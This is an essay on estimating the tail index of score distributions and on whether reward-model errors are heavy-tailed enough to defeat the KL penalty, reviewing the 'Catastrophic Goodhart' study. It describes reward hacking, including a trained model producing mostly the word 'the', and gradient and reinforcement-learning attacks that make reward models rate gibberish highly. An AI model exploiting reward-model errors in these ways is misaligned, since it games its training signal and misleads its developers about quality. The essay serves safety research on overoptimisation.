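# Estimating tail indices from adversarially searched samples

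## Tail indices and the estimators that assume random draws

The tail index of a probability distribution measures how quickly extreme values become rare. Engineers and insurers use it to plan for events larger than any on record when they set the height of dikes or the size of reserves. Someone evaluating an AI model can use it to assess whether the scores of the model's outputs could be so extreme that a few rare cases dominate the average.

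The question is most pressing for a reward model, a network that rates a language model's outputs so that the language model can be trained to get higher ratings. If the rating errors are heavy-tailed, the trained model may get enormous ratings by producing rare, badly overrated outputs, even under the usual penalty on its KL divergence (a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from where it started).

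The base distribution is the distribution whose tail we are studying, such as the text a language model normally produces. Each text receives a number called its score, S. The tail function gives, for every value x, the probability P(S > x) that a text from the base distribution scores above x.

### Heavy tails and the index ξ

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail function P(S > x) falls more slowly than every decaying exponential. Formally, e^(λx) · P(S > x) is unbounded as x grows, for every λ > 0. A distribution is light-tailed if some decaying exponential bounds its tail function. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the exponential and the Gaussian are light-tailed.

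The tail index, written ξ, comes from a limit theorem about large values. Fix a high threshold u, keep only the scores above it, and record by how much each one exceeds u. Under mild conditions the distribution of these excesses approaches a single two-parameter family as u rises, as Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, set out in a review of more than 40 procedures:

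P(S − u > x, given S > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ depends on the threshold, and the shape ξ is the tail index.

When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ. The variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 0.5, and the mean is also infinite when ξ ≥ 1, so the sample average does not converge to a finite value. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). When ξ is negative, the scores have a finite upper limit at u + σ/|ξ|.

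A positive ξ therefore implies a heavy tail and a negative ξ implies a light one, but ξ = 0 covers some tails of each kind. Let r(x) be the reciprocal of the hazard, which is the tail function at x divided by the density at x. For smooth distributions, ξ is the limit of r′(x) as x moves out into the tail. The stretched exponential, with P(S > x) = exp(−x^β) and β between 0 and 1, has r(x) = x^(1−β)/β. Its derivative is x^(−β) · (1−β)/β, which goes to zero, so ξ = 0. Yet the tail is heavy by definition, because exp(−x^β) falls more slowly than every exponential. The lognormal, the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is Gaussian, also has a heavy tail and ξ = 0. If the logarithm has variance s², then r(x) is close to s²x/log x far out, and r′(x) shrinks roughly like s²/log x.

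The convergence is slow. The table gives r′(x), the local shape of the tail, at the score that one draw in a hundred exceeds and at the score that one draw in a million exceeds.

| Distribution | Tail | Local shape at 1 in 100 | Local shape at 1 in 1,000,000 | Limit ξ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | light | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gaussian | light | −0.13 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Exponential | light | 0 | 0 | 0 |
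| Stretched exponential, β = 1/2 | heavy | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | heavy | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Power law, α = 4 | heavy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the 1-in-100 level, a lognormal and a power law with exponent 4 have almost the same local shape. An evaluator with a few tens of thousands of scores works at about that level and would probably report a positive ξ for both. Further out, the lognormal's local ξ falls towards zero, but its tail stays heavy. So when ξ is zero, even a perfect estimate of it doesn't determine whether the tail is heavy or light.

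### The Hill estimator

For positive ξ the most common estimator is one that the statistician Bruce Hill introduced in 1975. Draw n scores at random and sort them from the largest down, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. Choose a number k much smaller than n. Then average the logarithms of the ratios between each of the k largest scores and the next score below them:

H = (1/k) · [log(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + log(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + log(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)]

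*Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) explains that the logarithm of a power-law variable follows an exponential distribution. The mean of that distribution is ξ (or 1/α). Exponential variables are memoryless, so their mean excess over a threshold is the same for every threshold. The average excess of the logarithms above log xₖ₊₁ therefore estimates ξ. For an exact power law, H equals ξ times the average of k independent exponential variables with mean 1, which gives a standard error of ξ/√k. With k = 300 and ξ = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.03.

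This argument assumes random draws in two places. The excess logarithms have mean ξ only if all n scores come from the single fixed distribution whose tail is being estimated, and the error shrinks like 1/√k only if the draws are independent, so that each of the k terms adds new information.

### Peaks over threshold

The second standard method, peaks over threshold, allows ξ to have any sign. Choose a threshold u, either as a fixed value or as the score xₖ₊₁. Subtract u from each of the k scores above it to get excesses y₁, …, yₖ. Then find the σ and ξ that maximize the log-likelihood of the generalized Pareto distribution:

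−k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

The resulting estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k if ξ is above −1/2. Belzile and Davison caution that in small samples the normal approximation can be poor and the bias large. The fitted curve also gives the tail function beyond the threshold, which is the share k/n of scores above u multiplied by (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This method also assumes random draws. The log-likelihood adds up one term per score, which is correct only if the scores are independent. It uses the same σ and ξ in every term, which is correct only if the scores share a distribution. And k/n estimates P(S > u) only if nobody searched for high scores. An optimizer that searches for them undermines all three steps. Statisticians have remedies for one milder violation, in which the values are dependent but still come from the distribution under study. In a weather record,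 for example, extremes arrive in clusters because one storm lasts several days, and early applied work kept only the largest value of each cluster.

Setting σ = ξu in the generalized Pareto formula gives ((u + x)/u)^(−1/ξ), the pure power law behind Hill's estimator. Hill's method is thus a peaks-over-threshold fit with the scale constrained to equal ξu. When this constraint is justified, it greatly improves precision. At ξ = 0.5 the standard error is a third as large as that of the unconstrained fit, which would need nine times as many exceedances to match it. If the scale does not equal ξu, however, Hill's estimator is biased, and its standard error does not reflect the bias.

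### Exponential scores and a movable zero

Suppose an evaluator draws 30,000 scores from an exponential distribution with mean 1, without knowing the distribution. The tail is light and the true ξ is 0. With k = 300, the threshold is near log(100) ≈ 4.6. The excesses y above it are again exponential with mean 1, so the expected Hill estimate is the mean of log(1 + y/4.6), or about 0.18. The standard error formula gives 0.18/√300 ≈ 0.01. By that formula, the estimate is 17 standard errors above zero, and it implies a power law with exponent 5.5.

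Those 17 standard errors carry no information, because the standard error is Hill's estimate divided by √k, so the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is √k whatever the data. The formula assumes a power law and cannot detect its absence. More data helps only slowly. With k still at 300, the evaluator would need about 2.6 million exponential draws before the Hill estimate fell to 0.10.

Adding 10 to every score leaves their spread and ranking unchanged, but it raises the threshold to 14.6 and lowers the Hill value to about 0.06. Subtracting 4 from the original scores instead lowers the threshold to 0.6 and raises the Hill value to about 0.82, well into the range where a power law has infinite variance. Moving the zero point can therefore produce any positive estimate. This happens because the method ties the scale σ to the threshold u. The data fix σ at 1, which pushes the estimate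 of ξ towards roughly 1/u.

The zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons between pairs of outputs, and each comparison uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the model's preferences unchanged. A Hill estimate computed from raw reward scores therefore depends partly on where training happened to put the zero. The problem is less visible with river levels and insurance losses, which have a natural zero or at least a conventional one.

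The problem also arises for genuine power laws. Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, note that Hill's estimate stays the same when the data are multiplied by a constant but changes when a constant is added. They simulated samples of 10,000 from a power law with exponent 2.36, shifted them by various amounts, and let an automatic rule choose k. As the shift grew, the estimates moved further from the true value and varied more, because fewer observations were large enough for the shift to be negligible. Their method estimates the shift together with k. On simulated power laws with exponents 1.5, 2 and 2.5, it gave average estimates of 1.48, 1.97 and 2.46, but with a larger standard deviation than the ordinary method has on unshifted data.

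The peaks-over-threshold method avoids this difficulty because subtracting the threshold u cancels any constant added to the data. A typical fit to the exponential sample gives an estimate near 0. With k = 300, the standard error is 1/√300 ≈ 0.058, and the 95% interval is about −0.11 to 0.11.

That interval is valid but wide for the purpose. It contains ξ = 0.1, a power law with exponent 10. Under an exponential with scale σ, a score that has passed the threshold has about a 2 in a billion chance of exceeding it by 20σ. Under the power law with the same scale, the chance is about 17 in a million, some 8,000 times as high. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take more than 1,500 exceedances. Even then it would contain zero, so it would not rule out stretched exponentials or lognormals, for which ξ = 0.

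### Choosing k or the threshold

Both methods require the user to choose where the tail begins. A high threshold keeps few scores, which makes the estimate erratic, while a low threshold keeps scores mostly from the ordinary part of the distribution, where the limiting formula does not hold, which biases the estimate. As n grows, k should grow too while k/n shrinks, which rules out always taking the top 5%. Users usually plot the Hill value against k and look for a flat stretch, but the plot is hard to read because the curve wanders like a random walk.

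After testing the available threshold-selection procedures in a large simulation study, Belzile and Davison concluded that "no approach is entirely satisfactory". In most real data the bulk changes gradually into the tail, so there may be no correct threshold. They also tested a rule that uses the true 99.9% quantile, which is unknown in practice, and picks the threshold whose estimate comes closest to it. The thresholds it picked were usually between the 87% and 90% quantiles, lower than one might expect. They took this as a sign that the variability of the estimators matters as much as the choice of threshold.

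Their running example, 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova between 1878 and 2016, shows how much the choices matter. Fourteen procedures built on the generalized Pareto fit gave values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24 and once-in-a-century rainfalls from 108 to 125 millimetres. Twenty-one procedures built on Hill's estimator or close relatives gave values of ξ from 0.20 to 0.51 and once-in-a-century rainfalls from 48 to 348 millimetres. This is the pattern one would expect from a tail whose index is small and whose scale is not tied to the threshold, but it does not prove that Hill's estimator overestimates ξ for Padova, because the true value is unknown.

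The generalized Pareto fit has its own bias, which the standard error does not capture. Belzile and Davison fitted the distribution to ten million Gaussian exceedances, far more than any applied study would have. The true ξ is 0, but the fitted values were −0.123, −0.117 and −0.088 with thresholds at the 90%, 95% and 99% quantiles. Even the estimate of −0.088 is about 300 standard errors from the true value. The fit matched the Gaussian quantiles very well down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, so the error in ξ hardly affects moderate extrapolation. But it is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to classify the tail, because the fitted ξ describes the tail near the threshold, while heavy and light tails are defined by their behavior in the limit.

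### What the theory guarantees

Ideally, a rule for choosing k from the data would come with a guarantee. This is difficult because, as Boucheron and Thomas (2015) describe in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, for any schedule of k there is some power-law-type distribution on which the bias disappears arbitrarily slowly. Most earlier guarantees therefore assumed something about how fast the tail approaches its limiting form, which is hard to check on data.

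Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025) dropped that assumption in *Adaptive tail index estimation*. Their rule computes Hill's estimate along a grid of values of k, each about 10% larger than the last. It stops when the estimate at the current k differs from the estimate at any smaller k by more than random variation would explain, and it returns the previous k. They compare the rule with an ideal k, the largest on the grid at which bias does not exceed random variation, which can't be computed in practice because the bias is unknown. They prove that, with a probability the user sets in advance, the rule's error is at most about three times the error bound for the ideal k. The result holds at finite sample sizes for every tail with ξ > 0, provided the draws are independent and the sample is large enough.

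The theorem's guarantee is loose in practice. With 30,000 draws, 95% confidence and an ideal k of 3,000, it allows an error of roughly two thirds of ξ, so a true value of 0.5 could produce estimates from about 0.16 to 0.84. In their simulations, Lederer and colleagues set the permitted failure probability to 0.9 because smaller values often made the rule stop too late. At that setting, the theorem guarantees only a 10% chance of success.

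The simulated errors were often much smaller than the bound. With 10,000 draws from a power-law-type distribution whose density has infinitely many gaps, the newest rule had a typical relative error of 10%, compared with 17% for the rule of Boucheron and Thomas and 37% for a 1998 rule by Drees and Kaufmann. On a smooth distribution with ξ = 1, shifted by 10, the order reversed, with errors of 35%, 19% and 13%. The arbitrary choice of zero reduces accuracy here too, most of all for the newest rule. For exponential data, where ξ = 0, the theorem gives no guarantee.

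No method can remove all of this looseness. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*, studied distributions whose tail function differs from an exact power law Cx^(−α) by at most a constant times x^(−α(1+β)). The larger β is, the sooner the tail approaches its limiting form. If β is known, the best achievable error shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+1)). If β is unknown, they proved that for any estimator, some distribution in the class produces an error of at least order (n/log log n)^(−β/(2β+1)) with probability at least 1/4. They also built an estimator that attains this bound, and Boucheron and Thomas later matched it with a version of Hill's estimator.

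Adapting to an unknown β multiplies the error by only a small factor, about 1.3 at n = 30,000 and β = 1. The value of β matters far more. Ten times as many draws cut the error by more than half when β = 1, but by only about 17% when β = 0.1. Over this class of distributions, no method can reliably estimate β to determine which case applies.

The direction of an error also matters. If an estimator returns (1 + θ)α instead of α, the extrapolated probability of an event of size x is wrong by a factor of x^(θα), which grows without limit as x does. In *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026) deliberately err towards heavier tails by multiplying Hill's estimate of α by 1 − θ. The probability of still overestimating α then falls roughly as exp(−k·f(θ)), with f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ). With k = 300, lowering the estimate by 20% reduces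 that probability to the order of 1 in 1,000. This is a sensible choice for an evaluator whose worst mistake is to call a dangerous tail safe, provided the scores are random draws, the tail is a power law and k is small enough for the bias to be negligible.

Even so, the guarantee holds only for each distribution separately, as n grows, and the same paper gives a short argument that no stronger guarantee is possible. For any distribution, one can replace the part above the level that one draw in t exceeds with a power law of any exponent. In a sample of n draws, the chance that at least one comes from the altered part is at most n/t. With 30,000 draws and t = 3 million, at least 99% of samples would contain no draws from the altered part. An estimator that guarded against every such alteration would have to report an extremely heavy tail whatever the data, which would make it useless.

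## A reward-model study that combined random draws with adversarial search

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used both random draws and an optimizer to investigate whether the errors of reward models are heavy-tailed. The paper first proved that the answer determines whether a standard training safeguard can work. It then examined two reward models and found rewards that looked light-tailed.

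### The safeguard

Developers usually train against a reward model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers call the language model in training the policy and its starting version the base model. The human judgements behind the ratings are limited and biased, so some ratings are wrong. Developers therefore add the KL penalty, and training maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(policy ‖ base)

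where U is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is an average over the texts that the policy writes. For each text, one takes the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base model. The hope is that a policy close to the base model will keep producing the kind of text that the reward model rates accurately.

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of a text (its utility) and X is the reward model's error. The penalty works if a policy with a small divergence can't gain much reward from X.

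### Why a heavy tail defeats the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high means within an arbitrarily small divergence of it.

The proof is a recipe. Shift the rewards so that their mean is zero, then pick a constant c and a high level t. Raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, scaling up everything above t by the same factor and shrinking everything below it slightly. This moves a probability of about c/t over a distance of at least t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The divergence is at most about

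(c/t) · log(1/P(U > t))

If the tail is heavy, log(1/P(U > t)) eventually drops below a·t for every positive a. The cost then drops below a·c for every positive a, so it goes to zero as t grows. Since c was arbitrary, the gain can be as large as one likes.

The table gives the cost in nats for c = 10, which raises the mean by at least 10 in every case shown.

| Base tail P(U > t) | t = 100 | t = 10,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
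| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, t^(−3) | 1.06 | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
| Stretched exponential, exp(−√t) | 0.67 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| Exponential, e^(−t) | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Standard Gaussian | 500 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

The stretched exponential has a tail index of zero, and the penalty fails for it anyway.

For the two light tails, other methods raise the mean by 10 with less divergence. The minimum is 7.6 nats for the exponential and 50 nats for the Gaussian, reached by multiplying each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. More generally, Kwa and colleagues' second theorem shows that under a light tail, a limit on the divergence also limits the mean, and the possible gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero.

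A third theorem extends the recipe to language models. It works because a model builds a text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so every distribution over texts has a policy that produces it. If the error is heavy-tailed and utility is light-tailed, some policies have very high rewards, almost no divergence, and no more utility than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

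Such policies exist, but training may not find them. To test whether it could, the researchers trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a deliberately heavy-tailed reward. The reward was the score from an ordinary reward model, which stood in for utility, plus an error term based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted β to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the reward passed a billion. The researchers note that clipping the rewards would have prevented this.

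### What light tails and independence buy

Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each text by e^(U/β), up to a constant. Since U = V + X, this factor is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the utility of the policy's texts is distributed as if there were no error. Weakening the penalty then raises average utility without limit if V has no upper bound. This result, the paper's fourth theorem, is encouraging for current practice.

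The printed theorem assumes only that both tails are light, which is slightly too weak. If X is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and β is 1 or less, the average of e^(X/β) is infinite and no best policy exists. The argument needs tails that fall faster than every exponential, as Gaussian tails do.

Kwa and colleagues also considered a cruder optimizer, which accepts only texts with a reward above a threshold. When X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, a very high reward almost always comes from a very large error, and average utility falls back toward its value with no threshold as the threshold rises. When X has a tail thinner than every exponential, average utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

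The study's simulation drew N pairs of utility and error, kept the pair with the highest reward (the sum of the two), and raised N from 1 to 65,536. Utility had twice the standard deviation of the error in most runs, so ordinary differences in reward came mainly from utility. With Gaussian error, utility kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t error (the latter has a power-law tail), utility rose at first. In five of six combinations it then began to fall once N reached roughly 100 to 1,000, so an evaluator who stopped at N = 50 would have missed the decline.

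### Tail plots from random draws

Kwa and colleagues studied an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, both of which had done reasonably well on a public benchmark. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. (The main text at one point lists Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the captions and the discussion of results make clear that it was Starling.) Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated, each starting from five random tokens. Llama sampled at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unaltered, so these sequences are random draws from a base distribution.

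The Pythia-based model's rewards on random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and a plot against the exponential distribution showed one outlier. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its plot and fluctuated over the rest. Kwa and colleagues judged Starling's results ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

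That judgement is reasonable because the estimate could have come from either kind of tail. In the earlier example, 30,000 exponential draws gave a Hill value of about 0.18.

On the Llama-written text, Starling's rewards were left-skewed and looked approximately normal, and the Hill plot never stabilized. Kwa and colleagues reason that the plot should stabilize if the tail is heavy, so they find no evidence of a heavy tail here. They give this result more weight because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

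The unstable Hill plot is weaker evidence than it may seem. The average reward on this text was apparently about −0.33, so the arbitrary zero of Starling's scale is near the middle of the data. As k grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and the plot drifts whatever the tail's shape. A lognormal tail, which is heavy, would not produce a stable plot either. The normal and exponential probability plots are better evidence because moving the zero doesn't change their shape.

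Even those plots cover only the range of scores in the random sample. With 16,000 draws, the highest score is about the level that one text in 16,000 exceeds. A policy that produces only texts above that level has a divergence of log(16,000), or 9.7 nats. If training allows a larger divergence, the policy could concentrate on texts rarer than any in the sample.

### A separate search for extreme scores

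Kwa and colleagues added a search because random sampling is an inefficient way to reach the far tail. They used an existing gradient-guided method that repeatedly replaces tokens in a sequence to raise its reward. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on 133-token sequences, with Starling as the target, and took about 8 hours on one H100 GPU. The highest-scoring sequence in their analysis had a reward of 2.2377 and a log-probability of −1339.70 under Llama 2-chat.

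Both Hill plots use only random draws, one from random tokens and the other from Llama's text. The searched scores did not go into the tail estimates, although the abstract could suggest that they did when it describes adapting "a discrete optimization method to measure the tails of reward models". The appendix plots the rewards and log-probabilities of the searched sequences separately, with no Hill estimate. The search was a separate check on whether a policy could reach very large rewards without incurring too large a KL penalty.

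This design avoids using an optimizer's output in an estimator that assumes random draws. But the search results then have no standard interpretation, so Kwa and colleagues had to work out what a single text found by the search means for the KL penalty.

### The KL price of one found text

Let q be the probability that the base model writes the found text x, and let s be the score of x. Whenever the base model writes x, it gets the score s. So for every level v below s,

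P(S > v) ≥ q

A text found by search therefore gives a lower bound on the tail function. Here the bound is e^(−1339.70), or about 10^(−582), at levels just below 2.2377.

Now consider a policy that copies the base model most of the time but writes x a fraction α of the time. It gives x the probability α + (1 − α)q, and it gives every other text 1 − α times its base probability. The divergence is

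KL = [α + (1 − α)q] · log([α + (1 − α)q]/q) + (1 − α)(1 − q) · log(1 − α)

When q is far smaller than α, the first term is close to α(log α − log q). The second is close to −α, which is negligible here. With α = 1%, log α is −4.61, and the two terms sum to about 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats. The average reward rises by 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257, so the ratio is about 520 nats per unit of reward.

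Both available versions of the paper print this calculation with two wrong signs. The printed KL divergence is α(log α − 1339.70), which would be −13.44, but a KL divergence can't be negative. The printed gain is α(2.2377 − 0.3329), which would be 0.0190. The stated gain of 0.0257 is correct if the base model's average reward was −0.3329. Both stated results hold once the signs are corrected.

A policy that produces only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the base model's own texts would also have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model. Kwa and colleagues conclude that such conditioning would raise the reward far more than the found text does. Making the found text more likely takes a large KL divergence because the base model is so unlikely to produce it. The text's log-probability averages about −10 nats per token over 133 tokens, or a chance of about 1 in 24,000 for each token.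 That is not much higher than the 1 in 32,000 chance each token would have if picked at random from Llama 2's vocabulary.

### Why the found text doesn't settle the question

Whether a tail is heavy depends on how quickly probability falls as scores keep rising. To support a heavy tail, a search would have to find texts at higher and higher scores whose improbability grew more slowly than their scores. A single text that scores only 2.6 points above the average, with an improbability of 1,340 nats, is far from that kind of evidence.

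It doesn't show that the tail is light either, because q is only a lower bound on P(S > v). P(S > v) is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that score above v, and q is just one term, so the sum can be far larger than q. For example, if each token of ordinary text has a surprisal of 1 nat, any particular 133-token reply has a probability of e^(−133), even if half of all replies score higher.

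For the same reason, 13.35 nats is only an upper limit on what is needed to reach that score 1% of the time. The recipe in the first theorem would raise the probability of every text scoring above v by the same factor, which would require 0.01 × (log 0.01 − log P(S > v)) nats. If one text in 16,000 scored that high, this would be about 0.05 nats.

If the search had found a text with the same log-probability and a reward of 10,000, a policy could have raised its average reward by about 1 by writing that text once in 10,000 replies, with a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats. The search found no such text, which is some evidence against a dangerous tail. The strength of that evidence depends on the chance that 1,000 iterations would have found such a text if one existed, which Kwa and colleagues did not estimate.

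### The caveats in the paper

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say there are more than 10^2000 possible token sequences, so they "cannot rule out" a tail heavy enough to cause problems in some situations. They suggest stronger optimizers for future work.

In a footnote, they add that a model with a finite context window accepts only a finite number of inputs, so its scores have a maximum and their tail can't strictly be heavy. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well over its range. This definition is sensible, but it makes heavy-tailedness a matter of degree, and the paper gives no threshold for "sufficiently large".

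The experiments also measured the reward U, while the theorems depend on the error X. The reward could be light-tailed despite heavy-tailed errors only if equally heavy-tailed utility cancelled them out, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely.

The most serious practical caveat is the assumption that errors are independent of utility. Earlier experiments had found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality. The fourth theorem implies that this should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the conflict, since the features that earn a text an undeserved reward may also make it worse. They mention two other possibilities, that better optimizers would find heavy tails in open reward models or that the reward models in the earlier work had heavy-tailed errors. If their preferred explanation is right,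 light-tailed errors do not protect against overoptimization.

The paper gives an example of how fragile the good result is. Utility is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but very high rewards come only from texts of middling utility, because only those have errors. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0. The correct value is 1, because among the middling texts, those with utility near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given reward. Either limit shows the fragility, because with independent errors of the same variance, average utility would have grown without limit.

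### Objections on the forum

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented the KL theorems before the paper's experiments appeared. It also reported that the highest rewards from two open reward models were below 100, which it called consistent with light tails. That figure means little without the spread of the rewards, since a reward model's scale is arbitrary.

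The post originally warned that it could be impossible to distinguish a policy exploiting a heavy tail from the base model by watching its behaviour, because the two act alike almost all the time. One commenter objected that a policy can't learn from extreme rewards unless they occur during training, and that rewards large enough to change the policy despite being rare should stand out in the logs. The commenter allowed one exception, a model that works out the reward function and produces the extreme outputs without having tried them. The reply accepted the objection but added that future training methods might be too opaque for anyone to inspect the rewards. The post's wording was changed from "impossible" to "difficult". I think the objection is right for today's methods, and an easy precaution would be to save the largest rewards from every training run and read the texts that earned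 them.

Another commenter asked what happens when utility and error are both heavy-tailed. A respondent answered that anything could happen, because limiting KL divergence barely restricts the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity, so any prediction needs an assumption about how utility and error are related. The respondent expected error to have the heavier tail by default, since reward hacking often produces very high values, but granted that this might change if the reward model were as capable as the policy and constantly updated. The commenter concluded that without independence the theory predicts effectively nothing. That conclusion is too strong for the case the theorem covers, where utility is light-tailed and a small divergence keeps it near its starting point.

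A third exchange was about a proposal to penalize changes in the situations an agent visits rather than in its actions. The reply was that the two lines of work are complementary, because a penalty on situations has the same weakness if it still uses KL divergence.

### Searches against newer reward models

Later work has mostly started from the conclusion that rewards are light-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write that common open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. They therefore created heavy-tailed rewards to study by raising the absolute value of each reward to a power as high as 10 and keeping its sign. Under the KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then collapsed.

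They had better results with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Writing the found text from 2024 in 1% of outputs gives 13.35 nats of KL divergence but about 1,330 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2. They also ran token-level attacks on reward models, and describe these as a setting where heavy-tailed rewards arise from the model's own vulnerabilities. Rewards gathered under attack need not have the same tail as rewards on ordinary text, so this doesn't overturn the earlier conclusion.

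Other papers have searched for high rewards without studying tails. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used a gradient-guided search to find whole replies with very high or very low rewards, because trying every sequence of several tokens would take too much computation. Many of the highest-scoring replies were ungrammatical. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes searches against process reward models, which rate the steps in a piece of reasoning. The searches try to raise the reward for flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. One version uses only real tokens. Another optimizes continuous vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. A base model can't write such an input, so even a very high score for one gives no lower bound on the tail function.

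In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce meaningless text that a reward model rates highly. Their main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on a leading benchmark. It gave GPT-5's reference answers an average score of 17.48 and random tokens −3.42. Text from two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78. On a second reward model, the attacks averaged 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

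These results weaken two parts of the 2024 evidence. Random tokens scored so badly that a tail plot of their rewards would not have revealed the gibberish that scores above 40. In one version of the attack, the average reward also depended on length, at about 7 when the text was cut off at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048. The 2024 search tried only sequences of 133 tokens, so it could not have found similar weaknesses in long texts if Starling has them.

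These texts still don't establish a heavy tail. Zhang, Huo and colleagues estimated no tail index and gave no base probabilities for the texts, so nobody can calculate the KL divergence needed to produce them. At 10 nats per token, as for the Starling text, a gibberish reply of 2,048 tokens would have a log-probability of about −20,000. Writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 200 nats and gain 0.26 over GPT-5's answers, a worse trade-off than selecting good replies. The actual divergence may be much lower, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models assign high probability to repetition once it has begun. Later measurements of reward tails rely on random draws, and no published study appears to have repeated the 2024 combination of tail plots and KL estimates for search results on a newer reward model.

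## How search changes the distribution of extreme scores

A tail index describes a score together with a base distribution, so one scoring network can have different indices on different kinds of text. For example, Starling's tail plots looked different on random tokens than on Llama's text. An optimizer produces texts from another distribution, the search distribution. A tail estimator applied to those texts estimates the index under the search distribution, which may differ from the index under the base distribution.

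Whether searched scores have the same tail index ξ as the base distribution depends largely on w(s), the number of times as often a search returns a score near s as a random draw does. If f(s) is the density of scores under the base distribution, the density of searched scores is w(s)·f(s). If w(s) levels off at high scores, this product falls at the same rate as f(s), and ξ stays the same. If w(s) keeps rising or falling, ξ can change.

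### Keeping the best of m random draws

The simplest search draws m outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Let p be the probability that a single draw scores above x. The winner scores above x unless all m draws fail to, so

P(winner > x) = 1 − (1 − p)^m ≈ mp

The approximation is too high by a fraction of at most about mp/2. Far enough out, the tail function of the winners is therefore m times the original tail function. The factor m cancels among scores above a high threshold, so the excesses have the same distribution as before, with the same ξ. If m varies between runs for reasons unrelated to the scores, the factor is its average.

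This requires a threshold high enough that mp is small, so that only a small share of the winners exceed it. For a power law and a large m, Hill's estimator is too high by about 3% when applied to the top tenth of the winners and by about 18% when applied to the top half. The usual rule that k should be a small fraction of the sample therefore still holds, with the winners as the sample.

If an evaluator runs best-of-100 a thousand times, about one base draw in 950 exceeds the threshold for the top tenth of the winners. This threshold is much further into the tail than the one for the top tenth of a random sample, which helps because, as Boucheron and Thomas show, the bias of Hill's estimator depends on how rarely base draws exceed the threshold. But the search uses 100,000 draws. An evaluator who saved all 100,000 scores could set the same threshold and would have about 105 scores above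 it instead of 100, so best-of-m saves storage but adds no information about the tail.

An alternative is to fit a distribution to all the winners. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the classical theorem that the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can only approach one of three types of distribution: Fréchet (ξ > 0), Gumbel (ξ = 0) or Weibull (ξ < 0). They caution that convergence is slow for Gaussian scores.

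Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, simulated 10,000 maxima of normal draws and found good agreement with the Gumbel distribution once each maximum came from at least 32 draws. However, a curve can fit well by eye while its shape parameter is still off. At the level exceeded by one Gaussian draw in 32, the local shape is −0.17, while the limit is zero.

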